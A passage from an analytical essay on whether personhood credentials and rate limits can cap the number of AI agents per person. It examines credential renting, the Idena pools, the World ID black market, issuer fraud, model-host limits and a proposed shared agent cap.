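2. Agent A asks to reserve it. In one indivisible step, the software checks that an item remains and reduces the number to zero.
3. Agent B asks to reserve an item, and the software refuses.
4. Agent A buys the item. If the shop confirms that the purchase failed, the software can make the item available again.

The check and the reservation have to happen in a single step. Otherwise, both agents could read "one item remains" before either had reserved it, and both would go ahead.

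This is a standard database technique, and it works for large teams of agents. The 1,000 agents in the Fermat follow-up claimed tasks in a shared database, which Martin says the team chose partly because it could handle that many agents writing at once. Claiming a proof step is much like reserving a purchase, since each creates a record meant to stop two agents from doing the same thing.

Failed connections are harder to deal with. Suppose agent A orders the item and gets no answer. The shop may have received the order, so ordering again could buy a second one. The usual remedy is to give each order a number and reuse it when the agent tries again, so that the shop can recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that this may fail with AI agents, because an agent that gets no answer might change the order, split it in two or use another tool, and the new attempt would no longer carry the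 old number. They recommend keeping the item reserved until the shop confirms what happened to the first order, even if the owner has since cancelled the agent's permission.

A person's agents need similar coordination when they share an anonymous quota. In the scheme where a counter runs from one to three, two of Ana's agents might both use the number 2 at the same moment and produce the same code. The forum would then refuse one of the posts, even though she had not used up her quota. In the version that penalises reuse, the two posts would reveal her secret. A shared record of which numbers her agents have used would prevent both problems.

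Who keeps the record depends on who needs protection. Zhou and Zhang are mainly concerned with agents that exceed what their user allowed. Ana can keep that record herself because she wants it to be accurate, and it can cover purchases from any number of shops. A forum that wants to protect its other members from Ana has to count her posts itself, because it can't rely on a record she controls.

### What each limit would have changed on Moltbook

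Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had no effective limit of any kind in early 2026, which makes it useful for comparing the different kinds. Wiz reviewed the site's security on 31 January and 1 February and reported 1.5 million agents with 17,000 human owners. Fortune names Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, as the author of the blog post about the review. The reviewers found the owners in an exposed database table of email addresses and X handles. Later papers that repeat the figures, such as *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), cite Nagli, so they are not independent confirmation.

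*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) separately counts 18,651 owner accounts on X, which is close to the other count. It also gives reasons to doubt that each account belonged to a different person. About 31% of the owners had no followers, and another 7% had handles in a pattern typical of automatic registration. If all of these accounts were duplicates belonging to the remaining owners, the average would rise from 88 agents per person to about 140. Some of them probably belonged to people who were new to X, so the higher figure only illustrates how much the average depends on how many different people owned the accounts.

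If Moltbook had required a personhood credential and allowed one account per person, 17,000 owners could have had at most 17,000 agent accounts, 99% fewer than the site advertised. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of those registered, had ever posted or commented, so the limit would have cut active accounts by about 91%. With up to six accounts per person, as in Ana's case, at least 45% of the active accounts would have had to be removed.

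The account limit would have mattered most for votes. Moltbook ranked posts by votes, as Reddit does, so a person with 88 agents could vote 88 times for the same post. *The Moltbook Illusion* found signs of bulk registration, which would make this easy. Of 22,020 agents in its first observation period, 31% had names that differed from at least two others only by a number or a common ending. The largest group of similar names, "coalition_node", had 167 members. Some groups may be coincidences, since many people might call an agent "Gpt", but the 167 coalition_node agents look like the work of one person or team.

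A limit on accounts doesn't restrict how often each account posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. Its owner could have posted at that rate under a limit of one account per person. A quota of ten posts a day would have capped the total at 150.

Harmful content was also concentrated. *Form Without Function* (2026) classed about 688,000 posts and comments on Moltbook as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and ten accounts produced 20.5% of them, an average of 14,000 each. If those ten accounts belonged to ten people, an account limit would have prevented none of that material, while a quota would have prevented most of it. A quota would have done much less about the other 79.5%, to the extent that it came from many accounts posting a little each. Moltbook would have needed moderators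 for that content even if it had required credentials.

A limit on running agents would probably have changed the least. Moltbook couldn't see how many agents were running, so the agent hosts would have had to enforce it. One running agent can post from 88 accounts in turn, so someone limited to one could have kept all their accounts and votes. The limit also wouldn't have applied to anyone who posted with a simple script instead of an agent.

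None of these limits would have worked until Moltbook secured its database. The exposed records included the API keys of all 1.5 million agents, and anyone who found them could post as any agent. An attacker could have used up thousands of other people's quotas, because Moltbook would have counted each post against the agent's owner.

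## Rented, sold and stolen credentials

The argument's fourth premise is that a credential keeps working for the person who enrolled. Suppose Ana has used her three credentials to open six accounts on a forum that allows two per credential. If she pays Ben to enrol and let her use his credential, she can open two more. The issuer has made no mistake, because Ben is a real person who enrolled once, and the forum has counted his accounts correctly. Adler and colleagues write of credentials that "it is difficult for malicious actors to obtain many of them". Issuers can stop Ana from enrolling many times, but they have much less control over what Ben does with his credential.

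### Why a service can't see a loan

When Ana uses Ben's credential, the forum receives a valid proof and a new code, just as it would if Ben had joined. Because the forum is anonymous, it can't ring Ben if it notices odd behaviour on the account, as a bank could.

In Porcelli's token system, a rented token looks just like one that a person has given to their own assistant, as the rules allow. Even a site that discovered a sale couldn't trace the token to the seller. Every token Ben sells comes out of his own allowance, but that only matters to him if he wants to visit the same sites.

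A stolen credential looks the same to the forum too. But a theft victim wants to cancel the key and report the thief, while Ben wants to keep the arrangement going. He'll tell Ana his passcode, approve requests on his phone and look into the camera when she asks. Most account security relies on the owner wanting to keep others out, so it does little to stop a willing lender.

Some people are in between, because they hand over a credential without knowing what it is.

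### The pools on Idena

The best-documented case is Idena, a cryptocurrency network whose members prove they are human by solving picture puzzles at the same time. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines who controlled Idena's accounts from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens. The findings reflect poorly on the network's original design but support the redesign that followed.

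Software couldn't pass Idena's test in those years, and very few people could take it for two or three accounts at once, so nearly every account had its own human test-taker. Idena paid each account for passing and for helping to run the network.

The study combined public blockchain records with community chats and private messages from operators. The first clue was groups of accounts sending their earnings to a single address at the same time. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the test, or found others to take it, for payment in local currency.

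Pools became easier to count in March 2021, when Idena let accounts register openly as a group. Operators had a reason to do so, because a registered pool could run one copy of the network software instead of one per account. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator held the members' private keys:

- Accounts joined or closed simultaneously or one after another.
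- Accounts sent the operator money they had earned before joining the pool.
- When an account closed, its locked savings went to the operator.
- The operator kept the members' new earnings and sent them to a currency exchange.

All 31 pools showed evidence of outside control, although two didn't match every sign. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, which left 23 separate entities. By May 2022, those 23 controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. The network had roughly 15,000 accounts at the time, so the average entity controlled about 260. The three largest controlled 19% of all accounts, averaging about 950 each.

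The true share was probably higher. The study didn't cover another 84 pools with more than 15 accounts each, which held 21.5% of the total, and it couldn't detect operators whose accounts never registered as a group.

Operators paid people outside the blockchain, so there is no record of individual wages. The study estimates that an account typically earned $14 per test session, with a range of $1.60 to $98, and that participants spent about 15 minutes every one to three weeks. At the median local wages it uses, 15 minutes of work was worth about 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia. An operator who paid those rates would have kept more than $13 of the $14, before other costs. Actual wages may have been higher, since few people would turn up at a fixed time for 18 cents.

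Some participants used modified software that hid their keys from them, so they may not have known they had an account. One Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them. Ohlhaver and colleagues call these arrangements "puppeteering". They can't rule out that some members knowingly hired an operator to manage their accounts, but they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from customers. Operators with about 14% of all accounts also said they paid people to take the test. Whether members understood the deal doesn't matter for premise 4, because one operator controlled hundreds of accounts either way.

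Idena tried to stop people from selling their accounts. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone with the private key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A buyer therefore risked losing the account if the seller had kept a copy of the key. A human also had to pass the test again at every session. According to the study, these rules discouraged sales, but operators responded by paying people on an ongoing basis.

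### The trade in World IDs

People were selling World IDs within a few years of the project's start. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* (May 2023) described buyers who wanted the sign-up bonus but were in China, where the app was unavailable. Gizmodo reported a price as low as $30 and sellers in countries including Cambodia and Kenya. Early reports said that iris data was for sale, but the company replied that people were selling verified World IDs instead. Selling verified IDs weakens a limit on credentials more than selling iris data would, because the buyer gets a credential that already works.

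The evidence from Singapore is firmer. In August 2024, the Singapore Police Force (2024) announced that it had arrested five people. Three of them had allegedly recruited people to sign up with World, then taken over their accounts in exchange for cash. Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones. By September, seven people were under investigation, according to *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (Wong, 2024). World told DL News that none of them was affiliated with the project.

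The suspected offence was providing payment services without a licence, so the case doesn't show that lending proof of personhood is itself a crime. But the police also warned that people who let others use their accounts would be liable for misuse. A seller who takes this warning seriously will want more money, though anonymity makes it harder for the police to find sellers.

Accusations have continued since the project changed its name from Worldcoin to World. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT blamed the project's verification system for creating a black market in accounts. Idena's pools were visible in its public records, but World ID is designed to hide that kind of activity, so this allegation is hard to check from outside.

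The buyers in the 2023 reports wanted free tokens, not more AI agents. The same credentials could serve either purpose.

### When software does the hiring

Finding 500 lenders used to take a lot of work, but software can now do some of it. RentAHuman, a marketplace for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 job advertisements publicly visible there on 20 February, the oldest from 5 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software.

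People can use those channels too, so AI systems may not have written all 99 advertisements. An agent that used the ordinary website would have been counted in the other group. Some of the posting was probably automated, though, since one account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart.

Excluding two joke advertisements, the pay offered ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. Many jobs had nothing to do with identity, but eight involved opening accounts for someone else, at a median of $13, and five offered about $4 for registering with a financial service and passing its identity check. That $4 is the closest figure in the study to a price for a personhood credential.

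Few of these offers led to a hire. The advertisements had 12,049 places in total, and the paper's figures imply that employers had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of them. Pay also doesn't reflect everything a worker gives up to do a job. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later study of the same marketplace, points out that workers may have to reveal their identity or location, or use a personal account, to prove they did the job.

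### The limit as a price

If a credential costs p and Ana has a budget of B, she can add

r = B/p

credentials, rounded down. For example, $10,000 buys 200 credentials at $50 each. Under the formula k(c + r), her maximum on the forum rises from 6 accounts to 2 × (3 + 200) = 406. A quota of three posts a day per credential would let her post 609 times a day instead of nine.

The number of accounts then depends on her budget. The table shows what $10,000 would buy at other prices, assuming the credentials are available and buying them doesn't raise the price.

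| Price | Where the price comes from | Extra credentials | Ana's total accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Offers on RentAHuman for passing a financial service's identity check | 2,500 | 5,006 |
| $30 | Lowest reported price of a World ID in 2023 | 333 | 672 |
| $50 | Illustration | 200 | 406 |
| $150 | An offer on RentAHuman for a verified financial account | 66 | 138 |

In practice, the price would rise as Ana ran out of people willing to sell cheaply. And if the $50 is a monthly rent, $10,000 pays for 200 credentials for a month, but only 16 for a year.

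But Ana can use each credential at more than one service. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies what one more identity costs an attacker who shares resources between identities, and a rented credential is easy to share. If 1,000 forums each allow two accounts per credential, Ana can open 400,000 accounts with her 200 rented credentials for $10,000, or 2.5 cents per account.

### When renting pays

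Renting is profitable when

k × v > p + h,

where v is what one account earns during the rental and h is the cost of finding and managing the lender. Suppose the rent is $50, managing Ben costs $10 and each account brings in $40. With two accounts per credential, Ana earns $80 and spends $60. If the forum allowed only one, she would earn $40 and lose $20. A service can therefore make renting unprofitable by giving each credential less to earn, even if it never catches a lender. This won't deter someone who is willing to lose money to sway a vote.

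Suspensions can also make a rental unprofitable. Suppose Ben's two accounts together earn $4 a day, or $120 over a 30-day rental, which is twice the $60 Ana spent. If the forum suspends them after ten days, they will have earned only $40, and Ana will have lost $20.

This works only if the suspension applies to the credential as well as the account. If the forum closes an account but lets the same credential open another, Ana carries on at no extra cost. If it blocks the credential, she has to rent a new one. If each credential lasts ten days, she needs 600 to keep 200 in use for a month, which raises the rent from $10,000 to $30,000. With only $10,000, she can keep an average of about 67 in use.

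The forum can block both of Ben's accounts at once only if it can link them. The ban would also apply to Ben, so he might ask for more money in advance, but only if he cares about using the forum. Ana can still use his credential elsewhere. An honest person can't simply start again if their credential was stolen or the forum suspended them by mistake.

### Checking the holder's face again

A service could ask for a fresh face check whenever someone uses a credential. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World's version for Zoom calls became available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. The early partners include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, but Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have also bought World's token, so their involvement is weak evidence that the check works. According to Singal, World's new package for banks also includes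 liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

A face check should stop a buyer who has the phone but no contact with the seller, but Ben can still look into the camera when Ana calls. At the Russian wage in the Idena study, ten seconds of his time would cost about 0.6 cents, although he would want more for being on call. World also acknowledges in its white paper that the camera picture may not be genuine (Ohlhaver and colleagues quote the passage). Selfies at enrolment have the same weakness.

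More frequent checks at unpredictable times would make Ben more expensive, but they would also interrupt honest users. Those users would have to keep a working camera nearby, and some would fail checks because of an injury or poor lighting. Someone whose agent works overnight would have to wake up for each check or let the agent stop.

### Making credentials expire

Expiry helps turn a single purchase into a continuing expense. If a credential lasts five years, Ana could pay Ben $50 once for all five. If Ben has to renew it in person every month and wants $50 each time, the same five years cost Ana $3,000. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* makes a related distinction between the cost of getting an identity and the cost of keeping influence over time.

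Idena's members had to prove their personhood every one to three weeks, which is more often than most people would accept for a website login. Even so, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. Frequent renewal didn't stop renting there, because the rewards were enough to pay people to keep renewing.

For honest users, renewal is mostly a waste of time. If the 18 million people who have been to an Orb each spent an hour a month going back, they would spend 216 million hours a year. Ana's 200 lenders would spend 2,400 hours, and she could pay them for it. People who live far from an issuer or can't travel would be the most likely to lose their credentials.

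### Letting the seller take it back

Another defence is to give buyers a reason to distrust sellers. Suppose Ben can sell his credential, then go back to the issuer, prove who he is and replace the keys. Ana might pay $100 for a credential that was sure to last a year, but if half of all sellers take their credentials back immediately, it is worth $50 to her. Honest sellers who want at least $60 then leave the market, so a larger share of those who remain are cheats.

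Ana can get around this by paying monthly, after Ben has kept his side of the deal. Idena's locked savings gave sellers a similar way to cheat buyers, and operators there switched to regular payments. Some participants probably did take accounts back, since operators complained of stolen balances, but the study found few such cases. A person who has never seen the key, or doesn't know what it does, is unlikely to try. From December 2020, Idena watermarked the test pictures with its web address to alert these participants. Pools kept growing, and Idena dropped the watermarks in August 2022.

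World planned to let people get a replacement World ID by returning to an Orb, but as far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, it hadn't built this by December 2023. Version 4.0 has since added optional recovery. It is unknown whether this has reduced sales of World IDs.

Even if recovery doesn't stop renting, it helps honest people who lose their phones. But it also creates a new way to steal a credential, by fooling the scanner or forcing the owner to stand in front of it. If the codes survive recovery, the owner is also left with any bans the buyer incurred.

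### Hiding how the credential was used

Designers of electronic elections have long worried about vote-buying. One remedy is to make sure voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. Suppose Ana pays Ben $5 to vote for her kettle in a secret poll. If he can change his vote later and can't show her the final one, she can't check whether he voted as she paid him to.

Ana could instead lock Ben's key inside a device that votes only as she wants. Proofs of complete knowledge are meant to prevent this by showing that somebody has free use of the key. Ohlhaver and colleagues object that the proofs don't show who. If Ben has given Ana the key outright, she can make the proof herself and cast the vote.

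Some voting schemes address this with fake credentials that look real but whose votes don't count, so a voter can sell a fake and keep the real one. Researchers are still developing registration for such systems. The computer scientist Bryan Ford's page *Personhood* lists a coercion-resistant scheme called TRIP from October 2025. Honest voters have to remember which credential is real, because a mistake could waste their vote without their knowing.

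None of this helps much with product reviews or forum posts, because Ana can look at the page and see whether Ben's review is there. A site could show a fake account's posts only to that account, but she would find out by checking from another account.

### Finding the groups, or paying them less

Reid and colleagues recommend backing up proof of personhood with statistical detection, which uses account metadata and behaviour to look for groups of accounts under common control. A similar method exposed Idena's pools. The method needs data that a privacy-preserving service may not have, and it can wrongly flag a family or an office whose members share an internet connection.

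Marketplaces can also screen their advertisements. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same advertisements, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. A careful buyer could also reword an offer to avoid being flagged.

Idena had more success when it limited pools' voting power by giving each registered pool one vote, however many accounts it had. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but about 2.4% of the votes. They still received 70% of the rewards, which seem to have been what their operators wanted.

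Idena then changed the rewards too, making them depend partly on how much money each account had locked up. Two of the three largest networks of pools later disappeared. The redesign may not have been the only reason, because the token's falling price also made pools less profitable. The change also put honest members with less money at a disadvantage, since people who locked up more could now earn more, and Idena gave up its aim of an equal reward for every person.

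## Which companies and institutions must be trusted for the limit to hold

Ana rents Ben's credential because no honest issuer will give her a second one. She could stop paying him if someone at an issuer were willing to give her a second credential, or if the forum stopped checking for repeated codes. The argument's fifth premise rules out both by assuming that issuers, services and agent hosts all apply the rules.

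### Issuers that invent people

When someone enrols, the issuer checks them and adds their commitment, a hash of the secret on their phone, to its public list. An employee who controls the list can skip the check, generate 1,000 random secrets on a laptop, hash them and add the results. Services accept proof that someone knows the secret behind an entry on the list, and the employee can produce that proof for every invented entry. An iris register also needs an iris code for each invented person, but the code is a string of ones and zeros, and software can generate a plausible one without scanning an eye.

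Adler and colleagues warn that issuers may exploit weaknesses they know of in their own systems to issue fraudulent credentials for their own benefit. An issuer that sold 1,000 invented credentials at $50 each would make $50,000, and no real person would later reclaim them from the buyers. An issuer can also become less trustworthy over time, for example when its staff changes.

Unlinkability makes this fraud hard to investigate. If the forum finds 300 suspicious accounts, it has only 300 codes. The issuer can truthfully say that it can't match them to entries on its list, even if it committed the fraud. The accounts might belong to invented people, to lenders like Ben, or to honest members who all copied the same joke.

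An auditor can instead pick entries at random from the list and ask the issuer to show that a person enrolled for each one. If 1% of the entries are fake, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one fake. A thousand fake credentials would be more than enough for one person to run a lot of agents, but to have the same chance of finding one of them among 18 million entries, the auditor would need a sample of about 54,000.

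Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, but they also want issuers to store as little as possible about who enrolled, which leaves an auditor less to check. If the auditor writes to enrolled people, a missing reply is weak evidence of a fake entry, because people move, die and ignore letters. The auditor may learn more by checking whether any employee can add entries alone.

Public enrolment counts can expose large frauds. Eleven million credentials in a country of ten million people would be hard to explain, but if only six million people have enrolled, a million invented credentials would not stand out. Counts for each office and day are more revealing. They can show, for example, that an office with one counter enrolled 900 people in eight hours, an average of 32 seconds each.

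If the forum accepts a credential from any of four independent issuers, one dishonest issuer is enough to give Ana unlimited accounts. If it requires credentials from two, both would have to cheat, but people who qualify with only one can't join. The forum also knows which issuer vouched for each account, so it can compare them. If it bans 8% of the accounts from one issuer and 1% of those from the others, it has a reason to investigate that issuer or stop accepting its credentials. The higher rate might instead come from members renting out their credentials, if that issuer's members are poorer.

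### Services with a reason not to check

World's hat shop gave away a $100 hat with each claim, so it had a good reason to turn away duplicates. A social network has less reason to, because duplicate accounts cost it little and make it look bigger. Moltbook, for example, advertised that it had 1.5 million agents but not that they had only 17,000 owners.

Adler and colleagues mention a suspicion that platforms tolerate AI accounts because higher user numbers let them charge more for advertising. The evidence for this is thin. Elon Musk accused Twitter of it in 2022, when he was trying to get out of buying the company. As far as Adler and colleagues knew in 2024, Cyabra, the company Musk commissioned to study Twitter's bots, had not published its data or methods. Adler and colleagues also found no standard way to measure how many accounts AI operates. In 2023, Twitter ended the free data access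 that researchers had used to estimate the number of bots.

Some services also earn money from agents directly. Exa, for example, charges for searches beyond its free quota, so a customer with 1,000 agents is valuable to it.

A service can weaken the limit without announcing it. It could accept World IDs backed only by a selfie, or allow fifty accounts per credential. It could also change the stated purpose with every sign-up, so that the same person never produces the same code twice. Its users might still see a "verified human" badge on every account.

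A researcher with one credential could test a service by trying to open one more account than the limit allows, but this wouldn't reveal whether the service exempts favoured customers. The service could make cheating easier to spot by publishing the code and proof behind each account. Anyone could then check that the proofs are valid and that no code appears too often. But if an issuer has invented people, their codes would also pass these checks.

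Issuers have limited power over careless services. In India, private companies need the government's authorisation to identify people by their Aadhaar number, and the government can withdraw that authorisation. But in most of the anonymous systems described earlier, anyone with the issuer's public information can check a proof, so the issuer can't easily cut off one service.

### What an agent host can count

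The forum can count posts and accounts, but only agent hosts can count running agents, and some can do it better than others. Companies that run the whole agent on their own computers can count the loops exactly, including those of any sub-agents.

In the other common arrangement, the customer's own program runs the loop and sends the model company a request at each step. The company can't tell whether sixty requests a minute come from one busy agent or sixty slow ones. It can count the requests in progress, but an agent waiting for a web page to load has none. If each agent spends a fifth of its time waiting for the model, 500 simultaneous requests are enough for about 2,500 agents.

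### What the model companies limit in 2026

None of the limits in the table below applies to a person across all of their accounts. OpenAI sets its limits at the organisation and project level, "not user level". Alibaba Cloud counts the combined use of all users, workspaces and keys under one root account. The other figures come from Anthropic's *Rate limits*, DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, Google's *Limits and Plans* and its help page for Gemini, and *Rate Limits* from DeepInfra, which runs other developers' models for its customers.

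| Product | What the company limits | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interface for programs | Requests and tokens per minute or day, and monthly use | Organisation, with further limits per project |
| Anthropic's interface for programs | Requests and tokens per minute, and monthly spending | Organisation |
| Anthropic's managed agents | 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar items | Organisation |
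| DeepSeek's interface for programs | 500 or 2,500 simultaneous requests, depending on the model | Account |
| DeepInfra | 200 simultaneous requests per model, by default | Account |
| Alibaba Cloud | Requests and tokens per minute | Root account |
| Google's coding agent, Jules (July) | 3, 15 or 60 tasks at once, depending on the plan | Individual account |
| Google's Gemini app, top plan (May) | 3 agent tasks at once | Individual subscription |

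Google's limits come closest to a cap on running agents. But when a family shares a subscription, each member gets a separate Jules allowance. Someone with five accounts on the top plan could run 300 tasks at once.

Most of the other limits restrict how fast an organisation can use the models, but still allow many agents. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem averaged about 1.2 million tokens a minute. Anthropic's highest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 2 million output tokens and 13,000 requests a minute, so a team that size could fit within it.

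Managed agents are easier to count, but Anthropic's page on rate limits lists no maximum number of sessions running at once. At 300 a minute, an organisation could start 18,000 sessions in an hour. It would usually reach its spending limit first, because the lowest standard tier allows $500 a month, or less than three cents for each of those sessions. The highest allows $200,000, or about $11 each. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, an agent can have at most 25 sub-agent threads at a time within a session. Agents in what Anthropic calls a workflow run don't count towards the 25.

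These limits also rise with a customer's budget or needs. OpenAI moves organisations to a higher tier automatically as they buy more. DeepSeek grants higher limits on request at no extra charge, and in January 2025 it had no rate limit (Willison, 2025). OpenAI says its limits prevent abuse, share access fairly and keep the load manageable. They work well enough for those purposes, but the argument depends on a limit that customers can't raise by spending more.

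*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Rate limiting gets the top rating for readiness because the major companies already do it. Ansari also considers twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in role and capability. Rate limiting is relevant to six of them, and Ansari rates it adequate against two and partly adequate against the other four.

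If Ana uses an app whose developer buys access to a model, the model company may see only the developer's account. OpenAI advises developers to set usage limits for their own users. In some cases, DeepSeek sets a limit for each end user, but the developer supplies the label that identifies the user, so a dishonest developer could use a new label for every agent.

### Identity checks at the model companies

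OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the check that comes closest to a personhood credential. To use certain products or models, a customer may have to show a government-issued identity document and take a selfie. Each individual can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported an earlier, looser rule that let one document verify one organisation every 90 days, or four a year.

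OpenAI could limit the number of agents per person, at least for individuals, if it required everyone to pass this check and tied the limit to it. But customers who fail the check can keep the access they already have, so the rule doesn't limit how many unverified accounts a person can open.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company is introducing identity and business checks "for a few use cases". Individuals show a physical document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The page doesn't mention a limit on how many accounts one person can verify.

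SiliconFlow, which runs other companies' models, has limited use by customers who haven't verified their identity. An older version of its rules allowed them up to 100 requests a day on two DeepSeek models.

All these checks reveal far more about a customer than a limit on agents requires. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what would happen to their data. A host could instead accept a personhood credential, which would let it count a customer's agents without learning the customer's name, though a bank card might still reveal it.

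The idea of customer checks for computing predates these programmes. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify customers who were developing advanced AI, much as banks verify account holders. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI called for similar rules for foreign customers, and the Commerce Department published proposed rules in January 2024. The rules were still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

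Egan and Heim's scheme focused on the training of powerful models and would have identified customers without limiting their agents. Ansari points out that checking people who only use a model is a different task. Training usually involves a few large customers with long computing jobs, while everyday use involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Ansari says model companies currently authenticate accounts and trace requests, which falls short of the full customer checks a regulator might require.

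### When the principal is a company

Most of the limits above apply to organisations, and one person can control several. In many countries, registering a company takes a few days and a modest fee. If a host allows each principal twenty agents and treats a company as a principal, Ana can have twenty in her own name and twenty more through each company she sets up, so with nine companies she would have 200 at that host.

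The host could count each agent against the employee who starts it. But if Ana's company has 40 employees, she would then control 800 agents through them. This would resemble an Idena pool made up of paid employees. Their credentials would be used for the employer, so premise 4 would fail even if nobody lied. It is also unclear whose allowance should cover an agent that runs every night on a schedule.

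Counting agents against a company's owners would catch Ana's nine companies, but only if ownership records were accurate and she hadn't paid a friend to appear as the owner. It would also require her to give up her anonymity. A large company with thousands of shareholders may have no single person to count against, and a business with 5,000 staff would reasonably want more than twenty agents.

A host could base a company's allowance on the size of its payroll. An auditor or tax office would then have to confirm that the employees exist, adding another institution that must be honest for the limit to hold.

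### Models that people can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and no host can count all the agents. *AI Identity* concludes that nobody can enforce a single running copy of a model unless it is tied to particular hardware. For example, a chip might block unregistered copies. Chip makers would have to cooperate, and older chips without the feature would be unaffected.

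Ana still has to pay for the hardware. Her agents still need a credential at any service that requires one from everyone, so running them at home doesn't get her a seventh account on the forum.

Any company with enough servers can also host a model whose weights are published. One such host, SiliconFlow, could restrict its own unverified customers, but it couldn't stop them from using the same DeepSeek models elsewhere.

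### Adding up the hosts

Suppose that J hosts each allow one person m agents, and that the person runs H more on their own hardware. The most they can run is

J × m + H.

With ten hosts and twenty agents at each, that is 10 × 20 + H = 200 + H.

The limit holds only if every host links all of a person's accounts and companies to that person. If each host counts Ana's nine companies separately, she can run 2,000 + H agents. J isn't fixed either, because her maximum rises by twenty when an eleventh host opens.

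The hosts can all be honest and still allow this total. Each sees a different anonymous code for Ana, so none of them knows that she is using the other nine. To lower the total, they need to share information about how many agents she is running.

### A cap shared by all hosts

The hosts could share a limit without learning who is behind each agent by using the numbered codes that let a forum accept three posts and refuse a fourth. The design below is inferred from how those codes work and does not describe an existing system. Suppose the hosts agree on a common name and a cap of M = 20 agents at a time.

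1. To start an agent, Ana's phone picks an unused number i from 1 to 20. It computes F(s, "agent hosts", hour, i) from her secret s and proves that the code is valid.
2. The host looks for the code in a list shared by all hosts. If the code is new, the host adds it and starts the agent. Otherwise, it refuses. As with the shared record of purchases, the check and the addition have to happen in a single step.
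3. At the start of the next hour, every agent needs a new code. A host stops any agent that doesn't get one.

If Ana has twelve agents at one host and eight at another, all twenty of her codes are on the list. A third host will refuse any of them, and she can't produce a valid proof for a 21st code.

The codes look unrelated, so the list doesn't show that the twenty agents belong to one person. The first host knows that its own twelve agents belong to the same customer if they share an account, but it doesn't learn about the other eight. Each code has to stay on the list until the hour ends, even if its agent finishes early. Otherwise Ana could use number 7 at one host and then at another, and both hosts would see the same code.

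The computing and storage required seem manageable. Twenty agents running all day need 480 proofs, which would take a phone about eight minutes at one second each. The phone has to stay on overnight or prepare the codes in advance. If all 18 million people who have been to an Orb ran twenty agents each, the list would hold 360 million codes for each hour, or about 12 gigabytes at 32 bytes per code.

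Getting everyone to cooperate would be harder. The hosts would have to accept the same issuers, because a person with three credentials gets three sets of twenty codes. They would also need the same rules for companies and sub-agents. A host that sees only requests would have to rely on its customers to report how many agents they were running. Somebody would have to keep the list online, and that operator could secretly remove codes for a favoured customer unless the hosts kept copies to compare.

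One host that ignores the list is enough to defeat the cap. If nine hosts comply and the tenth doesn't, Ana can run twenty agents across the nine and as many as she can afford at the tenth. The complying hosts can't detect the extra agents, because those agents were never put on the list. The tenth host would also profit from breaking the rule, because it would attract customers who had reached their cap elsewhere.

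A government could require hosts in its country to use the list, but Ana can use a host abroad. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs everyone and some failures are beyond any one organisation's control.

Services could respond by refusing agents that don't show a code from the list. But the tenth host could register one code and let 1,000 agents share it. The forum could stop those agents from flooding it by limiting posts per code, but it could already apply the same limit to Ana's credential without the hosts' help.

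## Whether each person should have exactly one credential

Ana can open six accounts on the forum because she qualifies with three issuers it accepts and it allows two accounts per credential. If there were one issuer for the whole world, she would have one credential and two accounts. She could make three posts a day instead of nine, and a cap of twenty agents per credential, shared by all hosts, would limit her to twenty agents instead of sixty. Anyone who wants the tightest limit on agents therefore has a reason to want exactly one credential per person, worldwide.

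### What a single credential would improve

Renting credentials would become more expensive if each person had only one, because someone with three can keep one and rent out the other two. Adler and colleagues argue for a limit at each issuer partly because honest people lose more by selling their only credential. The same reasoning supports a single credential overall. If people like Ben would rent out their only credential for $50 but a spare for $10, Ana could rent 200 credentials with $10,000 under a one-credential limit, or 1,000 if people had spares.

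Limiting each person to one credential would also make bans more effective. A forum that allows one account per credential could keep an abusive member out for good, whereas someone with three credentials could come back twice. A person with three passports would also get no more credentials than a person with one.

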